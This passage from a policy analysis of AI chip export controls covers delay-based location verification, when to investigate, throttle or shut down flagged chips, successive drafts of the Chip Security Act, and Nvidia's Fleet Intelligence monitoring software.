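In the last row, a chip flagged twice is slightly less likely to have been diverted than a chip flagged once, because every lawful chip that failed the first check fails again, while a few diverted chips pass the second.

If failures were fully independent, about 26% of lawful chips would fail at least one daily check in a month, so a regulator would have to count consecutive failures and ignore isolated ones.

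Errors can also affect many chips together. *Securing Internet geolocation* (Abdou, 2018) describes how a machine that relays traffic for many computers can build up a queue until the geolocation method rejects all of them. Chips behind an overloaded data-centre gateway could fail together in the same way. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) notes that an attack on a landmark server's clock could make it report false times, which would affect chips at many sites. If 2,000 chips at one site fail at the same moment, the regulator therefore has only one piece of evidence about the site.

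A second check is therefore more useful if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separately measuring the delay to the chip's reported location, so that current congestion doesn't count against the chip. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the regulator could time replies from an ordinary server it knew was in the same building. If that server was also slow, the new route would explain the reading, although the chips could still be elsewhere. If the server replied in 5 ms and the chips took 40 ms, the regulator would have more reason to ask the owner for an explanation. Having the chips returned or inspecting them on site would be better still, because neither relies on the network.

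### What harm and cost might be worth

A chip's price gives a minimum for *C*. The import limit in Burga's draft values an H100 at about $25,000, or $14 a day if the chip lasts five years. At that rate, 2,000 idle chips cost their owner about $27,000 a day. The true cost is higher, because the owner still pays for staff and the building and may lose customers.

*H* is much harder to value. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. But that is the hardware's market value, and a chip that helps design a weapon may have cost the same as one that recommends products to shoppers. *H* therefore depends on a judgement about national security, and reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

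One way around this is to work out what a decision implies. With the same limit as before (*a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3), shutdown is better than a limit only if *H* is at least:

- 1.8 times *C* when the chance of diversion is 49%
- 3.5 times *C* when it is 33%
- 23 times *C* when it is 7%

A regulator that shuts down chips with a 7% chance of diversion should be able to defend the last of these ratios in public.

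The false-alarm rate is easier to determine, because anyone with access to enough chips at known locations can measure it. According to the unsigned memo, the accuracy of checks in permitted countries still needs testing. Until someone tests this for AI chips on the networks they actually use, the 1% in the example is only a placeholder.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives every diverted chip the same *H*, but a chip can do more harm as part of a large cluster. AI Frontiers mentions a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that smugglers sent to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. It would make sense to shut down a group of that size on weaker evidence than a group of ten.

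The harm to a lawful owner also grows with the size of the cluster. Chips that train a model together have to wait for each other, so stopping one can stall the rest. If each chip had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, each check of a 2,000-chip cluster would flag about 20 lawful chips. Checking every chip daily would mean 730,000 checks a year, so the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 730,000 for the owner to expect no more than one wrongful shutdown a year. Automatically shutting down a chip after a single flag would be unworkable for such a cluster unless the checks were far more reliable than the ones Abdou and his colleagues tested.

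The model has so far compared equal periods, but a lawful owner may clear up the doubt within days, while a smuggler never will. Suppose a restriction lasts nine days for a lawful chip, and a diverted chip would otherwise run for 60 days before investigators dealt with it. The threshold odds then fall to 9/60 of their earlier values. With *H* = *C*, a limit becomes worthwhile at 7% and a shutdown at 21%, down from 33% and 64%. A regulator that reviews evidence quickly can therefore justify acting on much weaker suspicion.

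Investigations can be slow. Tom's Hardware reports that US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore company linked to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang says his company has counted every chip. Shutting down all of Megaspeed's chips at the start would probably have ruined a company that may be innocent. But if Megaspeed is guilty, leaving the chips running has allowed more than a year of illicit use.

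A sudden shutdown can do much of its damage immediately, by crashing a training run or making a customer miss a deadline. A smuggler training a large model over several months, however, gains relatively little from one more day. Both facts favour waiting briefly for better evidence before a full shutdown, as long as the wait has a fixed time limit.

Shutdown should reduce demand for smuggled chips more than investigation alone, provided that the lock is hard to defeat and smugglers believe it is. A buyer in Shenzhen who pays $40,000 for a smuggled chip expects to use it for years. If the chip would otherwise last four years but has a 95% chance of stopping after a month, the expected value of its use falls to about $2,800, and few people would still pay $40,000. An investigation without any restriction mainly threatens the sellers, shippers and shell companies that American or cooperating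 police can reach, and it leaves the buyer in China with a working chip.

Deterrence also changes *p*. If it reduces the share of diverted chips from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that a flagged chip is diverted falls from 49% to 9%. As a scheme deters more diversion, it should therefore require more evidence before restricting a chip.

Careless smugglers will fail the checks first, and others will learn from them and adapt. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 50% while false alarms stay at 1%, a flagged chip has only a 34% chance of being diverted. The diverted chips that still pass will probably belong to the best-funded owners, whose *H* may be the highest. Brass and Aarne estimate that a private fibre line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk, which could make a chip seem closer than it is, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. This may be too expensive for an owner with ten chips but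 affordable for one with thousands.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the secret key that identifies a chip. They propose identifying the chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This would make it harder for another machine to answer in the chip's place, but would do nothing about slow routes.

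In the model, a dollar lost by an innocent company counts the same as a dollar of harm prevented. Many people would give the company's loss more weight because the government inflicts it on someone who has done nothing wrong. Counting *C* double when *H* and *C* are otherwise equal raises the threshold for a limit from 33% to 50%, and for a shutdown from 64% to 78%. The concern is more serious when false alarms affect a whole site, since one owner may lose everything while the others lose nothing.

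### When each response makes sense

Automatic shutdown is easiest to defend when a fast, signed reply shows that the chip can't be in its licensed country, as in the Taipei example. A lawful chip at its declared site can't produce that reading unless someone has stolen its key or tampered with a landmark. The chance of diversion is then close to 100%, and shutdown is best for almost any plausible *H*. The owner may still have moved the chip with permission that the regulator failed to record, so even this rule needs a way to correct mistakes. AI Frontiers suggests that chips which deactivate or limit themselves outside authorised places could also help an underfunded BIS, although making this secure may require more extensive technical changes.

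Those arguments are much weaker when the doubt comes from slow or missing replies, as it usually does. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a first flag justifies shutdown only if *H* is nearly twice *C*, and the required ratio is much higher at the error rates Abdou and his colleagues measured near the edges of their triangles. Someone who thinks diverted chips could contribute to a catastrophe may accept even a ratio of 23. But that person should also want a second kind of evidence, because a shutdown triggered by routing faults would not help prevent the catastrophe.

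A graduated limit suits cases where the evidence is too strong to ignore but too weak to justify a shutdown. Brass and Aarne compare imperfect location checks to email spam filters, which people rely on even though some spam gets through. The comparison fits limits better than shutdowns, because a wrongly filtered message is usually still in a folder where its owner can find it, and a lawful owner under a mild limit can still do some work. The case for a limit fails if lawful and diverted chips do the same kind of work, or if the harm comes from tasks that a bandwidth limit doesn't affect.

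Investigation alone is the better choice when diversion is unlikely, the group of chips is small, or the checks haven't been validated. Avellar and Grunewald take this approach, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports location checks that can't alter a chip's performance, even if the chip has moved. A false alarm then means some lost time and paperwork for a lawful owner, so investigators can follow up much weaker signs of diversion. It also takes up government time, but if the 990 lawful chips flagged in the example belong to one or two data centres, investigators have only one or two network faults to explain.

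The main drawback of this restraint is that chips beyond the investigators' reach keep running. A regulator can reduce this problem by investigating first and limiting the chips if the owner doesn't provide evidence by a deadline. The owner's silence by then is some evidence of illicit use, and a routing fault doesn't explain it, though one could slow a second reply from the chips as easily as the first.

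On-chip restrictions may also look more proportionate if the alternative is not selling the chips at all. Burga points out that controls expanded until they covered all but 18 countries in 2025, and argues that such broad limits make American firms less competitive and push supply chains away from US technology. A buyer who accepts a location lock and suffers a wrongful nine-day shutdown each year loses about 2.5% of the chip's working time, while a buyer who can't get a licence loses all of it. Accepting the lock could be worthwhile if it persuades the government to allow the sale. If a location check without a lock would be enough, the buyer takes on the extra risk without any benefit.

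## What United States law asks for

Location checks may soon stop being optional for buyers. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of verification for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Under the Act, officials, not the chip, would respond to a failed check. Companies would check that nobody had diverted their chips, a rule could require them to report failed checks to BIS, and BIS would decide whether to investigate.

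The Act is not yet law. Its supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. On 3 December 2026, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it. Her sources said that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's account of the endorsement the same day.

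At that point Congress had not published the final text, though Eastland's sources expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package and send it to the president. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. Eastland's sources said the Act had undergone "minimal changes" but did not give its wording. The best available guide is an amendment to the defence bill from June 2026, though the final version could differ in ways that matter here.

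The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Transformer, recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. This recommendation put no duty on exporters.

### How the duty to verify and report has changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later, with Foster among his seven cosponsors. The two bills impose the same duties and differ mainly in that only the Senate bill gives the Defense Secretary a part in the studies it orders. By the end of August, Huizenga's office had a much-revised discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

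The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Committees sometimes approve a bill by voice and record individual votes later, which may explain the difference. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, contains Huizenga's later proposal to add the Act to this year's defence bill.

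The table compares these versions. The March 2026 entries rely partly on passages from the committee's text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What chips need | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
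| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The mechanism fails to confirm that there was no such diversion, including where there is evidence of tampering | The same as March, if Commerce chooses to require reports |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
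| Permitted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Audits, company certifications, timing checks or other methods | About four options, including audits and timing checks | Audits, company certifications, timing checks or other methods |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

The change in the reporting trigger matters most for a chip whose location is uncertain. Suppose a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur takes 40 ms to reply to a server in Singapore, so it could be in Malaysia or China. Under the May 2025 bills, the exporter would have to report "credible information" that the chip was somewhere else. A slow reply probably doesn't qualify, so the exporter could reasonably not report it. Under the March 2026 text, the exporter would have to report because the check had failed to rule out China.

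The March text softened this by allowing "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Commerce would have to decide how long that is. A data centre that had just changed its internet provider might be able to fix the problem before BIS heard of it.

The June amendment then made the reporting duty uncertain. The March text required a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, while the amendment requires one that "may include" it. If Commerce left it out, a company could fail to confirm where its chips were and have no new duty to tell anyone. BIS could still ask, because the June text lets Commerce require anyone involved in designing, selling, securing or exporting the chips to supply information for its records. But BIS would have to know which company to ask, and officials could respond to failed checks much better if companies reported them.

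The 2026 texts also define diversion more narrowly. The May 2025 bills covered any chip whose location or user differed from the licence application, so moving a chip from Malaysia to Thailand would have triggered a report. The 2026 trigger covers only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A reply to Singapore in 5 ms would therefore pass, because it rules out China even though it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. This makes false alarms less likely, but a chip in Kuala Lumpur whose owner secretly rents it to a Chinese military laboratory would pass every check.

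### Verification without a signal from the chip

Under the June amendment, a chip may not have to report its location. Commerce could instead accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. It could also accept regular certifications from an American company, or another company it considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for and under its continuous control. Other options are timing checks with a landmark server, or any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips. Requirements could vary by region and by company. For example, an American cloud provider might certify its own chips in Malaysia, while chips that a small reseller had sold to a nearby data centre had to pass timing checks with a landmark server.

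This flexibility helps air-gapped sites, which could have audits instead of timing checks, but it also allows weaker evidence. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this concern. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, since the word "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

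Rehman also argues that the Act should require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Every version of the Act only allows Commerce to do this. A requirement seems right, because inspectors need a list to check against.

Commerce would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. The June amendment adds that it does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical hardware changes. Both provisions favour firmware updates and inspections over new chip designs. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. The duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about chips that smugglers had already moved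 to China.

Commerce could also waive the requirements. It would have to find, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the Act. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with a quantitative analysis. Separately, Commerce would have to tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser export controls. Looser controls could make verification worthwhile for a buyer who would otherwise struggle to get a licence.

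### "Not required" does not mean "prohibited"

The June amendment includes a rule for interpreting the Act: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require certain mechanisms, including any that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means region locking. The wording also seems to cover partial limits, since throttling a chip's interconnect bandwidth reduces its capability.

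The May 2025 bills had no such clause, but the August 2025 draft included it in nearly the same words. Rehman's excerpts from the March 2026 text don't include it, but the committee's version probably did, because the drafts from before and after do.

The clause does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, but it leaves open whether Commerce may require them. To prohibit such a requirement, Congress could have written "the Secretary may not require" instead. The clause also doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding a kill switch by choice. Supporters sometimes describe the clause as a ban, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it as evidence that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the quotation doesn't support that claim.

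Whether Commerce could require a kill switch depends on its other powers. The first stage of the Act covers only mechanisms for verifying that nobody has diverted a chip. A kill switch doesn't verify this, so the first stage gives Commerce little basis for requiring one, and a court might read the clause as further evidence that Congress didn't want Commerce to do so. The Action Fund is therefore right that the Act's first requirements would not put kill switches in chips. But the June amendment also provides that nothing in it limits Commerce's other enforcement powers under existing export law. If Commerce can already make a shutdown mechanism a condition of an export licence, the clause probably wouldn't take that power away.

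### The study that critics feared

The strongest legal basis for a kill switch was in the May 2025 bills. They required Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That could mean slowing a chip, removing a feature or shutting the chip down. The study was also to cover methods for verifying what work a chip was doing, and any other method Commerce thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

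The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that American manufacturers would in effect be installing kill switches. It warned that a shutdown could endanger lives if the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure and the surrounding systems had no backup. It said policymakers might well choose this option, and cited the 2024 RAND proposal for offline licensing as evidence of growing support.

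This went too far in treating a study as a decision, but the bills did connect the two. If Commerce found a further mechanism appropriate, the bills would have obliged it to require the mechanism on every covered chip within two years of completing the study. The mechanism was meant for stolen chips, but lawful buyers' chips would have carried it too, because nobody knows at export which chips smugglers will divert.

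The August 2025 draft removed the items on modifying functionality and verifying workloads. It kept the general item on any other method for preventing unauthorised use, and it still obliged Commerce to require whatever improvements the study identified. But under the new kill-switch clause, Commerce would not have to require a shutdown mechanism even if the study recommended one.

| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
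| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill-switch clause | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Study names methods to modify functionality | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Study can cover other methods of preventing unauthorised use | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Commerce must act on the results | Yes, if it finds a mechanism appropriate | Yes, if it identifies improvements | No, it may | No, it may |

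The June amendment keeps the general item, so Commerce could still study throttling or shutdown. It must consider how each method would affect performance, whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat. If Commerce then finds a mechanism appropriate, it "may" require it within two years. The kill-switch clause has less effect in this version because Commerce has no duty to adopt any mechanism. An official who wanted to require a throttle could argue that the text permits it. A chipmaker could reply that Congress deliberately removed the item on functionality, and that the June text refers to "detecting" diversion, while the May 2025 bills also referred to "preventing" and "hindering" unauthorised use.

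The chipmaker's argument seems stronger when applied to a full kill switch, which the clause names. In any case, the question would not arise soon. If the Act became law this month, the study would be due at the end of 2028 under the June deadlines, and any resulting requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

### What BIS can already do

The Act would give officials more information about diverted chips, but they would mostly act on it with powers they already have. Under the June amendment, a breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the current controls. A wilful violation of that statute is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction.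 For the $300 million of servers in the October 2026 arrest, twice the value would be $600 million.

BIS can revoke export licences and put companies on the Entity List. It can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in American exports. If it believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days, and renew it, without first proving a case. Such an order is closer to a provisional restriction than most penalties are, because it also bars others from servicing American equipment the company already has. For an AI chip, that could include repairs and firmware updates, but the chip would keep running. Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines kept flying after BIS issued temporary denial orders against them in April 2022.

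Export regulations can also make it illegal to use a chip that still works. They prohibit anyone from using an American product that they know was exported illegally, so a buyer in Shenzhen who knowingly runs smuggled chips is violating US law, though American police can't easily arrest him. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to lawful exports as well. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a data centre can need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. BIS can penalise an operator that does this without a licence, but the rule doesn't stop the chips from working.

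No current rule appears to authorise BIS to disable or throttle an exported chip. BIS has come closest by making easier access to chips depend on technical checks. Burga reports that BIS required applicants for the National Validated End User authorisation to show that they could verify that chips had not left the destination country, and named delay-based location verification as a possible method. That authorisation came from the January 2025 rule that BIS later said it would rescind, so it is better evidence of what BIS can require than of what it requires now.

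BIS could perhaps use the same approach for a throttle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that exporters have no presumption of approval when they apply for a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to any it grants. Requiring chips to slow down after a failed check would go much further than requiring reports, and exporters might challenge the condition in court. The condition would also be useless until a chipmaker builds the throttle.

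To find diverted chips, US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in selected shipments under investigation, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Nation. Unlike timing checks, trackers can follow chips in transit. They provide evidence against the people moving the chips and, like the other tools, leave the chips working.

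This approach depends on having enough staff to follow up failed checks. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Act would require ten new full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their listed tasks are finishing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and writing reports, but not investigating doubtful chips. In the earlier example, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 1,940 of 100,000 chips. That is 194 for each new employee if they did nothing else, though many of those chips might share a single cause. The office expects the Act to lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies.

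### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence, and the chips would then enforce the restriction themselves.

Foster had a similar idea in early May 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, along with rules to track their location. The bill he co-sponsored ten days later included location checks but no start-up lock. The closest provision was a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, and that provision had been removed by August.

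Foster will have a better chance of getting a hearing next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. Those majorities aren't enough to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Foster would need some Republican support if President Trump opposed the bill. The unanimous committee vote in March shows that Republicans will support verification, but it is little evidence of whether they would support a lock.

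The kill-switch clause would not prevent Congress from passing such a bill, because it only governs how to interpret the Chip Security Act, and a later law can go further. But Congress might have to vote on operating licences before Commerce finishes its study of further mechanisms, which would not be due until late 2028.

A licensing law would also have to specify what happens when a location check is inconclusive. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip with an uncertain location keeps running unless officials find a way to stop its owner, whereas under an operating licence it stops unless someone renews the licence. If BIS fell behind with its cases, the Chip Security Act would leave some smugglers undisturbed. Under Foster's plan, the same delay could shut down lawful data centres unless the law required BIS to keep renewing licences during an investigation.

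## Where chipmakers and buyer countries stand

A licensing law like Foster's would work only if chipmakers built the lock and foreign customers kept buying chips that contain it. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, first offered location reporting as an option and now requires it of some foreign customers. It has not publicly accepted any way to disable a chip remotely.

### China's summons and Nvidia's answer

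On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, or hidden way around a product's security, in the H20. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, American calls for location verification had led to the questioning. These proposals caused Nvidia trouble in China when the Chip Security Act was still a bill less than three months old and Nvidia had not released any location software.

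Nvidia denied the claims. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported within a week that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, had repeated the denial. In his Nvidia blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also responded to Americans who wanted the government to require kill switches.

Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber says the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The Clipper Chip is a better comparison for the effect on trust than for the technology, because an operating licence doesn't have to give anyone access to a customer's data.

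Reber also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and phone features such as remote wipe, because those are optional and the user controls them. By this standard, voluntary location software is acceptable but an operating licence isn't, even if every buyer knows about it, because the owner can't turn it off. A bandwidth limit that follows a failed check would seem to fail for the same reason, though Reber doesn't discuss one. Nvidia is therefore objecting to the property that makes these designs useful, because a lock that the owner could turn off wouldn't restrain a smuggler.

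### What Fleet Intelligence measures

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. It promoted the software mainly for finding hotspots, power spikes and failing parts. The Standard reported that Nvidia had also privately demonstrated a feature that estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the feature would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services do. Wccftech quoted Nvidia as saying that neither the company nor a remote actor could disable its GPUs, the processors it sells as AI chips.

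Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It works like this:

1. The data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with Nvidia's service.
2. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to the service. It can read the server's settings but can't change them.
3. For an integrity check, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate on the chip.
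4. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This happens daily or whenever the operator asks.

The integrity check, a form of attestation, shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is. A failed check doesn't show that the chip has moved, since out-of-date firmware could also cause a failure. At the May release, the check worked only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. An H100 could report its temperature and power use, but the check couldn't verify its identity.

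Operators supply some of the location information. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide tells them to give the agent a "compute zone" at enrolment. Nvidia's older *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines these zones as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country. An operator could presumably label a server in Shenzhen as Malaysian, so the label is weak evidence of location.

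The delay measurement could expose a false label, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not specified exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It matters whether the chip itself signs each timed reply, as in the scheme Brass and Aarne describe. If only the agent replies, a server in Kuala Lumpur could answer promptly and pass on genuine integrity reports from chips in Shenzhen.

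The operator sees the results on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Sources disagree about how much Nvidia itself sees. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in prohibited regions, while Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. US officials can use the records when they audit a data centre.

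Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe an inventory report that operators can download with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia's service produced it. The signature doesn't show that the operator enrolled every chip. A company that bought 2,000 chips, sent 500 to China and enrolled the rest would have a validly signed report listing 1,500. The auditor would notice the missing 500 only by comparing the report with export records.

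### From an option to a requirement

Jacobs doubted that the original software would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia partly addressed this problem on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" of these companies. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

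The announcement came the day before Huang began three days of hearings and interviews in Congress about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Bloomberg saw the changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Nvidia's announcement a year earlier had not mentioned smuggling.

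The requirement applies to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover universities or manufacturers that buy their own servers. C4ADS traced some restricted chips through university purchases. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs are enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, a modest number compared with its own cloud fleet, which it put at hundreds of thousands in May. The figure doesn't show how many of the enrolled chips can pass an integrity check or how many have a location that Nvidia has verified. It is good evidence that the software runs at a useful scale, but not that it catches diverted chips.

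### What follows a failed or missing check

Nvidia has not announced any automatic consequence. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for customers that don't comply with the November measures. The technical documents describe what an operator sees and how to fix faults:

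| Event | What Fleet Intelligence does | Consequence Nvidia has announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chip fails the integrity check | Shows the result to the operator | None |
| The agent stops reporting | Shows the machine as offline and when it last made contact | None |
| The records place a chip in a prohibited country | Keeps records that BIS can use in an audit | None |

A missing report can have an innocent cause, such as the firewall and network faults listed in Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide. Operators can also choose to have machines removed from the list automatically after a set period offline. Removed machines still appear in inventory reports, and the service records each automatic removal, so this option doesn't give smugglers an easy way to hide a missing server.

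Suppose the data centre near Kuala Lumpur uses Fleet Intelligence and sends 200 chips to Shenzhen. If its staff don't reconnect them, the chips will appear offline. An alert could go to the operator, but the operator already knows the chips were moved. BIS would find out in its next audit, unless Nvidia noticed first and told it. In either case, the chips would keep working at full speed.

Nvidia's commercial responses affect the customer instead of the chip. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia therefore stopped selling to a customer it couldn't finish checking, much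 as BIS puts companies on the Unverified List when it can't complete its own checks.

Like a listing, a sales ban doesn't affect chips that the customer already owns. The Megaspeed ban also followed blocked physical inspections, so it doesn't show that a failed digital check would lead to a ban.

Nvidia could go further by withholding support or firmware updates after a failed check, but it has announced no such policy. Withholding updates would also interfere with later checks, because a chip might fail the integrity check only because its firmware is old, and the operator could truthfully blame Nvidia.

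Huang's testimony does not settle what Nvidia would do if Congress required a lock. He told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully". Nvidia would probably lobby against a bill like Foster's, but after making this promise it would find it hard to refuse to comply if the bill became law.

### The rest of the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected in March 2026 that chip tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Foster, by contrast, had told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. He has also described what Nvidia told him privately, but Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so the company's public actions are better evidence.

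Those actions make "infeasible" hard to defend as a general claim. Eight months after the association's objection, one of its largest members was requiring customers to use software that reports where their chips are. "Untested" is a stronger objection, because running software on 100,000 chips doesn't show how often it would place a lawful chip in the wrong country or how easily a determined owner could fool it. Regulators would need to know both before they let a failed check slow or stop a chip.

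The association's members include AMD, Intel and Nvidia, but its objection to mandatory tracking doesn't show what each company would accept. AMD sells chips to outside data centres, so a tracking requirement would affect it much as it would affect Nvidia. Google has traditionally kept its AI chips in its own data centres and rented out access to them. It therefore already knows where those chips are and can cut off a customer's account without building anything into the hardware, though it is harder for Google to know who is using them.

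### What foreign buyers have accepted

The United States licensed some H200 sales to Chinese customers in 2026, but China's government went beyond questioning Nvidia and restricted the purchases, according to an Nvidia filing described in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). China may fear American control over the chips, but it also wants to build up its own chip industry, which would give it reason to limit imports even if it believed Nvidia's denials. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence that Nvidia lost those sales because of concerns about tracking or kill switches.

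Chinese buyers don't always share their government's caution. Demand for smuggled Nvidia chips continued after the summons, and buyers risked losing their money and went without a warranty to get them. They might be less willing to buy a chip that could stop working a week after it arrived.

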